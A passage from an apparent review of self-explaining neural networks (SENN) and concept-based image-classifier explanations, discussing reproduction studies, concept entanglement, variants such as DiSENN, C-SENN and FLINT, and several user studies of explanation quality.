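Elbaghdadi and colleagues rebuilt SENN from scratch, partly because the public code seemed to have a major bug. Their version reached 98.9 percent accuracy on MNIST and 80.9 percent on COMPAS, close to the original results. However, the robustness penalty lowered its accuracy more than it had in the original.

The explanations were harder to reproduce. Elbaghdadi and colleagues had difficulty finding an example whose explanation made sense, and the examples they found were not representative. They think it would be too harsh to call the original results invalid, since many factors influence an experiment. Their study was a course project without a user study, so the verdict is based on the judgement of four students. Researchers tend to publish their better examples, so it is not surprising that typical explanations look worse. But someone who relies on the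 classifier needs an explanation for every image.

Gandini and Genoni reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–25 course project at the University of Trento. Their SENN also classified 98.9 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, but they found its explanations not meaningful and preferred those of two post-hoc methods, LIME and integrated gradients. Their analysis was mainly qualitative too. They credit the Amsterdam code, so the two projects are not independent.

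### Only one end of the scale

An activation is a number on a scale, and the images with the highest activations show only one end of it. Elbaghdadi and colleagues call choosing this end arbitrary. The images with the lowest activations might suggest a different interpretation of the same concept. The low end matters in SENN because a negative activation reverses the effect of the relevance score.

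Some units in a network respond to the absence of a feature. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a unit encodes an absence if adding the feature to the image lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight on that feature and a positive weight on something else. Suppose a digit concept measures the diagonal stroke minus any closed loop. The images with the highest activations would be 7s, which have a diagonal and no loop, and a reader would probably call the concept "diagonal stroke". Only the images with the lowest activations, perhaps 0s and 8s, would show that a loop lowers the activation.

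To demonstrate the problem, Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand to detect movement from left to right. Movement in the opposite direction lowers its output. This effect was visible in the image pairs with the lowest output but not in those with the highest. They also found that in ordinary image classifiers, the absence of a feature is especially useful for telling similar classes apart. For example, a network can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds.

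One recommendation is to show the lowest activations alongside the highest. For networks that set negative activations to zero, this means using the values from before that step, because afterwards a feature that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

The grid also depends on which images are available. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that a unit may respond to something that a dataset of real images barely covers, and that collecting many strongly activating images does not guarantee a coherent summary. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) warns that the interpretation can also change with the list of candidate names.

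### Several features in one concept

A concept can combine features that a person would treat as separate, which researchers call entanglement. Elbaghdadi and colleagues give the example of a digit concept that represents both thickness and roundness. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) describes a unit in a photograph classifier that responded to the edges of volleyball nets, some other grid-like textures, and balls high in the air.

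Most of SENN's training objective is indifferent to such mixing. Suppose that one concept measures a digit's thickness and another its slant, with activations of 3 and 1 and relevance scores for the 7 of 1 and 2. The contributions are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. A second network could instead use the sum and the difference of the two features as its concepts. Their activations are 4 and 2, and with relevance scores of 1.5 and −0.5, the contributions are 6 and −1, which also add up to 5. In general, for any invertible matrix $A$,

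$$\theta_c^{\mathsf T}h = \big(A^{-\mathsf T}\theta_c\big)^{\mathsf T}(Ah)$$

The two networks give every image the same class scores. They also have the same robustness loss, because $A$ cancels there too, and the decoder can undo the mixing before it rebuilds the image. But the contributions differ, and "thickness plus slant" is much harder to recognise in a grid of digits than thickness alone.

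Concepts are more likely to be entangled when there are few of them, because each has to carry more information. Parekh and colleagues tested this with FLINT, the system that trains an interpreter alongside an ordinary classifier. With only four concepts for MNIST, each concept became relevant to many digits, and the pictures meant to illustrate it showed a confusing mix of patterns. The interpreter's predictions also matched the classifier's on only 87.4 percent of test images, compared with 98.8 percent with 25 concepts.

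Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used only a handful of concepts in their digit figure to force the network to group digits into broader types. Using few concepts keeps the explanation short but makes each concept harder to interpret, so two of their conditions for a self-explaining model conflict.

### Sparse concepts can still overlap

SENN's sparsity penalty does not stop two concepts from overlapping. For example, one concept could respond to the diagonals of 7s and another to the diagonals of slanted 1s. Each image would activate only one of them, so the penalty would stay low even though both concepts represent the same kind of stroke.

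Sparsity works best for features that are absent from most images. It does little to separate thickness from slant, because nearly every handwritten digit has some of both.

### Nothing ties a concept to a word

SENN's training uses no concept labels or human judgements of the concepts. The reconstruction penalty helps a little by forcing the activations to describe the image. When Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT without its version of this penalty, most concepts showed no consistent pattern in the images that activated them most strongly. With the penalty, only a few concepts lacked a consistent pattern. Parekh and colleagues believe the penalty makes concepts more consistent but does not guarantee that they mean anything to a person.

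SENN may not even depend much on which concept is which. Parekh and colleagues shuffled the activations within each image, so that the relevance score meant for one concept multiplied the activation of another. They measured how far accuracy fell, in percentage points:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 0.5 | 10.9 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| FLINT interpreter | 87.6 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 74.9 |

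On MNIST, the accuracy of FLINT's interpreter fell to chance, while SENN's hardly changed. SENN would behave this way if its parametrizer recognised the digit by itself. Suppose the parametrizer gives every concept a relevance of 5 for the digit 7 and −5 for every other digit. Any set of positive activations, in any order, then produces the answer 7. Knowing what any one concept means would explain almost nothing about why the network answered 7.

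This is some of the strongest evidence against taking SENN's digit concepts at face value, but it comes from one implementation. Parekh and colleagues built their SENN with the help of public code, and Elbaghdadi and colleagues suspected a major bug in the public code they examined.

### Varying one concept at a time

Elbaghdadi and colleagues tried to fix both the entanglement and the display. Their modified network, DiSENN, replaces SENN's autoencoder with a β-VAE, which encodes each concept as a bell curve instead of a single number. The mean of the curve serves as the activation. The concept part of the training objective becomes

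$$\text{reconstruction penalty} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

where $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoded distribution for image $x$. The second term measures how far it is from a set of independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A larger $\beta$ pushes the concepts harder towards independence.

To display a concept, DiSENN encodes an image, changes one activation in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decodes the result each time. This produces a row of digits that covers a range of the activation's values. In one example, the digit's width changed across the first row and its angle changed across the second.

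The explanation of a 7 was less clear. One row shows the concept mentioned earlier, which favoured the 7 over the 5 and seemed to capture how the diagonal joins the top bar. Across the row, a round blob opens at the left to form a 7 and then turns into a diagonal stroke. The row allows a more specific interpretation than a grid of 7s would, but it still takes some imagination because the three shapes are quite different. Two concepts in the same explanation also overlapped. Elbaghdadi and colleagues concluded that DiSENN had eased the problem without solving it.

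Independence is not enough to identify the features a person would choose. If thickness and slant were independent and both followed the standard bell curve, their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, would also be independent and follow the same curve. The mixed concepts would therefore fit the target distribution as well as the separate ones. Locatello and colleagues published a general result of this kind in 2019, which Feng's lecture slides summarise as "disentanglement is impossible without inductive bias". An inductive bias is an assumption built into the model or its training that favours some solutions over others.

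### Separating style from class

Günther, Höhn and Schnuck used more information about the digits. Their network VaeSENN, which *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* describes, learns in two stages:

1. A first β-VAE compresses the image into a few "style" numbers. Its decoder also receives the correct digit, so the style numbers only need to record what the digit's identity leaves open, such as rotation or line thickness.
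2. A second β-VAE learns the concepts. Its decoder receives the style numbers, so the concepts don't need to record style.

The first stage worked at least partly. When the researchers changed one style number at a time for a 4, two of the numbers appeared to rotate the digit and one moved its horizontal line up or down. VaeSENN was about as accurate as SENN. Its activations also formed a smoother space, where decoding them after adding random noise gave more recognisable digits than in SENN. However, the researchers saw no clear improvement in how distinct the concepts were, and they acknowledged that their way of judging this might be too simple.

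Removing style also has a drawback. Once the decoder has the style, it mostly needs the concepts only to determine which digit to draw. The concepts are therefore likely to become class detectors, which explain very little. A stroke-based explanation might include the position of the horizontal line in a 4, but VaeSENN treats that position as style.

The same applies to their next design, VSiamSENN, in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. It trains on three images at a time, making the activations of two images of the same digit more similar and separating them from those of a different digit. Zheng and colleagues had found that small changes to an image could often give SENN the concepts of another digit. This rarely happened with VSiamSENN. The activations became more stable, but partly because training made them less sensitive to differences between images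 of the same digit.

### Concepts for driving scenes

Contrastive training, which compares images in this way, has also been used on larger images. *C-SENN* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) applied it to photographs taken from cars. The network decides which of four actions are possible: driving forward, stopping, turning right or turning left. The original SENN could not run on this dataset, so C-SENN drops the decoder and applies the robustness loss to the features of an object detector instead of the pixels.

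One part of their training objective pulls together the concept activations of scenes with the same correct action. Another part compares each scene with a copy in which white noise covers everything except the detected objects:

$$\sum_j (1-R_{jj})^2 + \lambda\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}R_{jk}^2$$

Here $R_{jk}$ measures how closely concept $j$ on the original images matches concept $k$ on the masked copies. The first sum favours concepts that stay the same when the background is removed, and so depend on the objects. The second sum penalises overlap between different concepts.

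The 21 learned concepts had little correlation with one another, so the method reduced duplication. They also had little correlation with the 21 concepts that people had labelled in the dataset, such as "green light". Heat maps suggested that one concept responded to a traffic signal, another to the right-hand side of each object, and another to the foot of each object. Sawada and Nakamura think the unfamiliar concepts could offer new insights. For example, they consider the right-hand sides of objects useful for deciding whether to turn right. But many concepts covered several objects at once, which they regard as a weakness. Heat maps also show only where in an image a concept responds, not what it responds to there.

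Low correlation between concepts also doesn't ensure that each one is easy to name. If thickness and slant are uncorrelated and vary equally, their sum and difference are also uncorrelated, yet neither has a natural name.

The network's predictions were good, with an average F1 score of 0.618. This score combines missed actions and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. A concept bottleneck model trained on the human labels scored 0.610, and the researchers' earlier version of SENN scored 0.539. The unfamiliar concepts were therefore about as useful for driving decisions as the labelled ones. That makes them harder to dismiss as noise, though it doesn't help explain what they mean.

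### Synthesised images

Another approach leaves the concepts as they are and improves the pictures. FLINT starts from a faint copy of a strongly activating image, at 30 percent brightness for MNIST, and adjusts the pixels over 300 steps to increase the concept's activation. For MNIST, it maximises

$$2\,h_i(x) - 6\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - 10\,\mathrm{Bo}(x)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and $\mathrm{Bo}$ penalises brightness values outside the normal range. The process strengthens the parts of the image that matter to the concept, while the rest tends to stay faint.

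This can narrow down the interpretation. The images that most strongly activated one clothing concept showed sandals with heels, and the synthesised images suggested that it detected a thin diagonal line surrounded by empty space. Another concept responded to white dogs, apparently because of the area around the eyes and nose.

The pictures can also show that a familiar word would be the wrong name for a concept. One concept for sketches mattered for both dogs and lions and responded to very similar curved strokes in each. These strokes formed the dogs' ears and mouths and the lions' manes. Someone who had seen only the dogs might have called the concept "ear".

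Parekh and colleagues also removed a concept by setting its activation to zero, then compared the decoder's reconstructions with and without it. For sketches of cats, this suggested that one of two similar concepts was mainly responsible for the left ear and the other for the right. They caution that the comparison may reveal little if the concepts are entangled.

Researchers still use simple grids of top images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows the five test images that activate each concept most strongly, so that readers can check whether the concept matches its name. *NeuronEye* (2026) masks everything except the regions that activate the unit, which makes it easier to see which part of the picture matters. *DUNE* (2026) tries to split units that respond to several things. It starts by collecting the image regions with the highest activations,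 so its results still depend on the images the user provides.

### Names from a language model

A verbal label is quicker to read than a grid. Norrenbrock proposed a way to match Q-SENN's features to human concepts without additional labels. Recent work often uses a language model to name the concepts.

*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) describes using a language model to interpret the units of a bird classifier, each of which is either on or off. The language model received a list of species whose photographs switched a unit on and a list of species whose photographs left it off, and was asked how they differed. For one unit, it answered "Terrestrial Woodland Foragers vs. Aquatic, Marine, and Aerial Specialists". The researchers found that this description fitted the photographs well, although the language model had seen only the species'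 names.

Using both lists shows both ends of the scale. But the classifier receives only pixels, with no information about feeding habits. The unit might respond to body shape, or to leaves and water in the background, and either could produce the same two lists. The name describes which birds activate the unit, but it doesn't identify what in the photographs activates it.

### Drawing the concepts

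*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa et al., 2026) uses a drawing to show how concepts appear in a particular image. Its main example is a facial expression classifier, a concept bottleneck model with 12 named concepts. Each concept is a muscle movement, such as raising the inner eyebrows, so its meaning is fixed in advance. The drawing only needs to show the reader what the concept looks like on the face in the image.

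SketchXplain makes a heat map for each concept and combines the maps, giving more weight to concepts that matter more for the predicted expression. It extracts fine lines from the photograph, including wrinkles, and keeps those in the highlighted areas. It uses these lines to choose the starting points for 24 curved strokes. Finally, it adjusts the strokes over 1,000 steps, which takes about ten seconds, to increase the sketch's similarity, as measured by the vision-language model CLIP, to both the photograph and the name of the predicted expression.

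In interviews, 19 people described how they recognised expressions from photographs and from various drawings. They often pointed at a part of the face or drew a line because they could not put a cue into words. This supports using drawings, since some useful concepts may have no convenient name. Participants generally found the sketches intuitive, and one noticed lines in a face only after seeing them drawn. But the sketches left out details such as gaze direction. The fainter strokes, meant to show lower importance, also distracted some people.

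Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drawing process goes beyond what the classifier computes, and call the result a plausible rationalisation. The last step pulls the sketch towards the name of the prediction, so a face that the classifier labels "angry" may look angry in the sketch even if the classifier relied on something else. The classifier can also misjudge which concepts are present in the image. It recognised 82 percent of expressions correctly, but its average F1 score for individual muscle movements was only about 0.60, so a clear sketch may show a movement that is absent from the face.

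## What have tests with people found?

Researchers have tested whether people like these explanations, whether they can find the same concepts in other images, and whether they can predict what the network will do, and the results differ a good deal across the three. Suppose a network labels an image as a 7, and the explanation lists a diagonal stroke, with a high relevance score, as the main reason. A reader may like that explanation because it is roughly how a person would describe a 7, and may be able to find the same stroke in other digits. The same reader may still be unable to predict how the network will label a slanted 1, which also has a diagonal stroke.

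The two student projects that found SENN's digit explanations unconvincing relied on the students' own judgement. Six studies, with between 20 and 465 participants each, tested later designs but not SENN itself.

### Choosing a favourite

Kumar and colleagues asked people to compare MACE, which estimates concept contributions for a trained classifier, with four heat-map methods. Each person saw explanations from all five methods for ten animal pictures and chose the one that best helped them understand the classifier's prediction. Two of the pictures appeared twice, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone whose answers did not match. That left 41 people and 410 votes:

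| Method | Votes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 198 | 48.29 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 167 | 40.73 |
| GradCAM++ | 39 | 9.51 |
| GradCAM | 5 | 1.21 |
| VisCNN | 1 | 0.24 |

People clearly preferred the top two methods to the other three, but the order of the top two is much less certain. If people liked both equally and every vote were independent, a gap of 31 votes or more would still occur about one time in ten. The evidence is weaker still because ten votes from the same person are not independent.

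The voters also could not know which explanation was right. A map that neatly outlines a fox's ears looks convincing whether or not the classifier used the ears. MACE found that the background contributed very strongly in most images for this same network. The questionnaire showed people saliency maps, and the paper does not mention showing the relevance scores with them, so the vote is not evidence that the scores help anyone.

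### Rating explanations

Ratings show whether people think an explanation is good, not just whether they think it is better than the alternatives. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) collected ratings from 39 volunteers for PCBM-ReD, a concept bottleneck model that uses language models to help name its concepts.

PCBM-ReD starts from patterns in the internal representation of the vision-language model CLIP. One language model describes the images in which each pattern is strongest. A second turns the descriptions into short phrases, such as "long-handled tool", and scores each phrase from 1 to 10. PCBM-ReD keeps only phrases that score above 6 and selects a set that rebuilds CLIP's image representations as accurately as possible. It represents each image as a weighted sum of the phrases' representations, and a linear layer turns this sum into class scores. The explanation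 is the three phrases that contribute most to the predicted class.

Each volunteer saw ten images with explanations from two of three methods: PCBM-ReD, a version of it without the scoring step, and LaBo, whose concepts come from a language model that has no access to the training images. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each of three statements: that the features were visually identifiable, that they described the image faithfully, and that they had a clear causal relationship with the prediction.

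PCBM-ReD received the best ratings overall, and Gong and colleagues report that the differences between all pairs of methods were statistically significant. In one sample question, a bad explanation supports the label "foxglove" partly by saying that the plant is "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which isn't visible in a photograph. PCBM-ReD did worse than LaBo on pictures of food. The researchers suspect that the first language model has trouble describing a cooked dish without naming it, while LaBo's concepts tend to mention the ingredients.

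The comparison with the version that lacks the scoring step also tests, on a small scale, whether a language model can stand in for human judgement. The language model scored which phrases would make good concepts, and people gave better ratings when PCBM-ReD used its scores. But the language model was instructed to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds. If a classifier recognises a bird by the water behind it, removing the phrase "water" makes the explanation look better without changing what the classifier relies on. Under its published settings, PCBM-ReD uses at least 650 phrases per image, which together can rebuild most of the image's representation. Information about the water could therefore still reach the class scores through phrases about something else.

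The volunteers saw only three of those phrases. When they rated the causal relationship, they were judging whether colourful plumage is a good reason to call a bird a lorikeet, and people can do that without knowing anything about the classifier. The study also could not show whether the explanations help people notice mistakes, because the classifier had labelled every image correctly.

The same problem affects a smaller set of ratings that Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) collected for *ConEx*. Their post-hoc method prompts the language model GPT-4o for typical features of each class, such as floppy ears for a golden retriever, and uses a segmentation model to find them in the images. It drops features that appear in fewer than 15 percent of the class's images or that cover too little of the object. Participants rated the remaining concepts for ten ImageNet classes on a scale from 1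 to 10. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. Participants did not rate any other method, so it is hard to judge how good these scores are. Features that GPT-4o lists as typical of a class should score well on fit even if the classifier does not use most of them.

### Agreeing with a description

Parekh and colleagues tested whether people see the same thing in a concept's pictures as the researchers did. They chose ten of the 24 concepts that FLINT had learned from sketches. For each concept, they showed 20 respondents three sketches per relevant class that strongly activated it, versions of those sketches synthesised to exaggerate the concept, and a written description. The respondents said whether the description fitted the patterns in the synthesised images.

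Four of the ten concept descriptions were deliberately wrong. The researchers made these harder to spot by relating them to the classes in the pictures, so a wrong description of a cat concept might mention another part of a cat. The 20 respondents accepted 77.5 percent of the correct descriptions (93 of 120), rejected 12.5 percent, and answered "don't know" for the rest. They rejected 83.7 percent of the wrong descriptions (67 of 80) and accepted 8.8 percent.

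This study is more informative than a vote or a rating because it included wrong descriptions. Someone who agreed with anything plausible would have accepted those too, but few people did. So the pictures contain patterns that different people can see.

However, confirming a description is easier than coming up with one, and several descriptions may fit the same pictures, as with SENN's grid of 7s. The researchers wrote the correct descriptions from their own reading of the pictures, so "correct" means that the respondents agreed with the researchers, not that the concept responds only to the described pattern. The survey also left out the concepts' weights, so a respondent could accept every correct description without knowing whether a concept counts for or against a cat.

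### Finding the odd image out

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) gave people no descriptions. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), like SENN, learns concepts without labels. They compared it with BotCL, which builds on SENN by adding an attention mechanism. One version of BotCL also adds a training term that encourages different classes to activate different concepts.

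There were 72 participants, mostly men and mostly in their twenties, and each answered 18 questions, half about each model. The questions came in three types:

- Find the one image out of five that does not belong to the concept.
- Look at four images of a concept and choose another image that belongs with them.
- Name the concept in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

People did better with LCBM's concepts on all three tasks. The largest advantage was 25 percent for finding the odd image out and 64 percent for completing the set. For the naming task, the researchers used a language model to measure how similar different people's answers were, and the similarity was up to 0.35 higher for LCBM. The study did not include SENN, although De Santis and colleagues used it as a baseline in their other experiments.

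People can find the odd image out without knowing what the concept is. The researchers note that the intruder in one sample question is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. One participant could answer correctly by thinking the concept is "mammal", and another by thinking it is "pale fur". The naming task can reveal such disagreements. The study also used the images that activate each concept most strongly, so it provides little evidence about whether people would recognise a concept in images that activate it at an ordinary strength.

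Another weakness of these tests is that they favour class detectors. On a version of MNIST where the classifier only has to tell odd from even, LCBM's ten concepts turned out to be the ten digits. On CIFAR-10, one of its 15 concepts corresponds to horses and another to trucks, both classes in the dataset. People can easily spot an 8 among four 3s, or a frog among four trucks. A stroke shared by several digits would explain much more but would be harder to see in a set of pictures. If designers choose between models by how easily people recognise the concepts, they may choose the less informative ones.

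### Matching a highlighted part to a concept

The main ConEx study comes closer to how someone would use an explanation. Fifty-eight people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to decide which of five candidate concepts, each represented by example images, matched the highlighted part. All five candidates came from the same class, so recognising the animal or object was not enough to choose between them. Participants also said which concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

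Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with ACE, which groups similar pieces of images, and with MCD, another post-hoc method that finds concepts automatically. Everyone saw explanations from all three:

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (%) | 58.5 | 34.3 | 72.1 |
| Concepts people said they recognised (%) | 49.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Similarity of different people's words for the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
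| Similarity of words for different concepts of one class | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure. People found its concepts easier to put into words, which is unsurprising because the concepts begin as phrases from a language model.

People said they recognised MCD's concepts at least as often as ACE's, but they matched MCD's concepts correctly much less often. People's sense that they recognise a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether they can find it in an image.

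The last two rows are most useful together, because a good concept should lead different people to the same word, and different concepts should lead them to different words. The two similarities differ by 0.24 for ConEx but by only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, so with those two methods people's words for one concept were hardly more alike than their words for separate concepts. These similarities are a rough measure because they come from word vectors, which often place opposites such as "left" and "right" close together.

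The percentages of correct matches are also hard to compare with guessing. Participants could choose up to three of the five candidates, and the paper does not explain how answers with more than one choice were scored. One random choice would be right 20 percent of the time, and three would include the right answer 60 percent of the time. This doesn't affect the ranking much, but it makes it hard to tell how well people did with ACE and MCD in absolute terms.

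### Predicting the classifier's answer

In 2022, Colin and colleagues published a protocol that tests understanding more directly. Participants study images together with the classifier's answers and its explanations. They then see new images without explanations and predict what the classifier will answer, even if they think it is wrong. To do well, they have to learn something general about the classifier from the examples.

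Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, used this protocol in the largest of the six studies. Their post-hoc method, VisionLogic, works with the features that enter a classifier's last layer. It has two main steps:

1. It sorts the features by their contribution to the predicted class and adds them up in that order, starting from the classes' constants. It stops as soon as the predicted class has the highest score.
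2. For each selected feature, it blurs parts of the image until the feature's activation crosses a threshold, and draws boxes around the parts whose blurring had this effect.

In the invented example of the 9, the first step would stop after concept 1, because the 9's score of 2.4 is already higher than the 4's 0.8 and the 7's −0.8.

The study recruited 531 people online, and 465 passed the checks. Each person worked on one pair of animals and received one type of explanation: none, an ordinary saliency map, or boxes from ACE, CRAFT or VisionLogic. There were three rounds, with 5, 10 and 15 training images, and each round ended with seven test images. The training images remained available during the test. Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted the classifier's answer correctly this often, in percent:

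| | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Saliency map | 63.0 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| ACE | 68.7 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| CRAFT | 60.5 | 89.4 | 78.5 |
| VisionLogic | 85.3 | 98.1 | 83.8 |

The first pair tested whether people could detect a bias in the classifier. The VisionLogic group did better than each of the other four groups, and the differences were statistically significant. Its accuracy rose from 75 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the third, while the group without explanations went from 66 to 70 percent.

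The second pair tested whether people could discover cues that an untrained observer would miss. VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but its nine-point lead over no explanation was not significant. The VisionLogic group had only 18 members, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. People without explanations were also already right 89 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Someone who simply recognises the animal will predict the classifier's answer whenever that answer is correct.

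The third pair dealt with the classifier's mistakes. Every group that received explanations did slightly worse than the group that received none, although the differences between the five groups were not significant overall. Geng and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same pattern for this kind of task. A possible reason is that a box shows which part of the image the classifier used, but not which classes that part counted for or against. If the classifier uses the ears to identify both kinds of fox, a box around the ears does not help anyone predict when it will confuse the two foxes. A signed score for each class might help, but the participants did not see any.

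VisionLogic was better than no explanation for one of the three pairs, while ACE and CRAFT were not better for any. The format may have put ACE and CRAFT at some disadvantage, because the researchers displayed all concepts as boxes to keep the comparison fair. ACE normally shows the image pieces themselves.

It is also unclear why VisionLogic's boxes worked so well. In a separate test on ResNet50, the boxes covered almost half of the image on average. The search found a box that deactivated the feature in 90 percent of cases, while a search using randomly placed boxes of about the same size succeeded in 81 percent. A single box is therefore rather weak evidence of what a feature responds to, and participants may have learned mainly from seeing many of them.

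### How many concepts can people take in?

A SENN with five concepts produces fifty relevance scores for one handwritten digit, and comparing just two possible digits involves ten of them. Norrenbrock allows about five features per class, and De Santis and colleagues also want short explanations to avoid overloading users, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". Limits on memory may not apply exactly, since an explanation stays on the screen, but readers also have to consider each concept's activation and its relevance for each class.

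The number of concepts needed depends on what the explanation has to achieve. To reproduce a decision, VisionLogic typically needed one feature for ResNet50, three for ViT-B/16, four for ConvNeXt-Base and seven for Swin-T. But these features only have to give the network's chosen class the highest score, and may leave out most of what determines how far it scores above the others.

VisionLogic's selection can also change when the classifier's predictions don't, because VisionLogic orders features by their contributions to a single class. In the example of the 9, subtracting 10 from concept 3's relevance for every class raises its contribution to the 9 from 0.4 to 4.4. Concept 3 then comes first and is enough by itself to produce a 9, with scores of 4.4 for the 9, 4.2 for the 7 and 3.4 for the 4. The explanation would switch from concept 1 to concept 3, while all the probabilities stayed the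 same.

None of the six studies compared short explanations with long ones. For example, PCBM-ReD's volunteers always saw three phrases, so their ratings do not show whether ten phrases would have been more informative or just confusing.

### Testing the scores themselves

In most of these studies, relevance scores affected what people saw only indirectly, if at all. PCBM-ReD and VisionLogic use contributions to decide which concepts to display. ConEx kept the ten most influential concepts of each class for its matching test. It also gives each concept a weight, the fraction by which the class probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out. If blanking out a beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak's weight is 0.25. Participants did not need to use these weights in the matching test.

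LCBM is the closest of the six designs to SENN in this respect. It computes a weight for each concept and class from a list of 128 numbers that represents the concept in the current image, so the weights can change from image to image. Its explanations show each concept's contribution, which is the weight times the concept's activation. LCBM's user study covered only the concept pictures.

A high score in any of these tests therefore doesn't show that people can read a table of relevance scores. Testing that would require questions whose answers depend on the scores, such as which digit the network will choose if a certain stroke becomes fainter. It would also require a comparison group that sees the same concept pictures with shuffled scores. If both groups did equally well, the scores would not have helped people beyond what the pictures did.

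Such a test could also reveal problems with the display. In the invented example, deleting concept 2 makes a 9 slightly more likely, even though the concept has positive relevance for 9. A careful reader would expect the opposite unless the explanation also showed the scores for 4.
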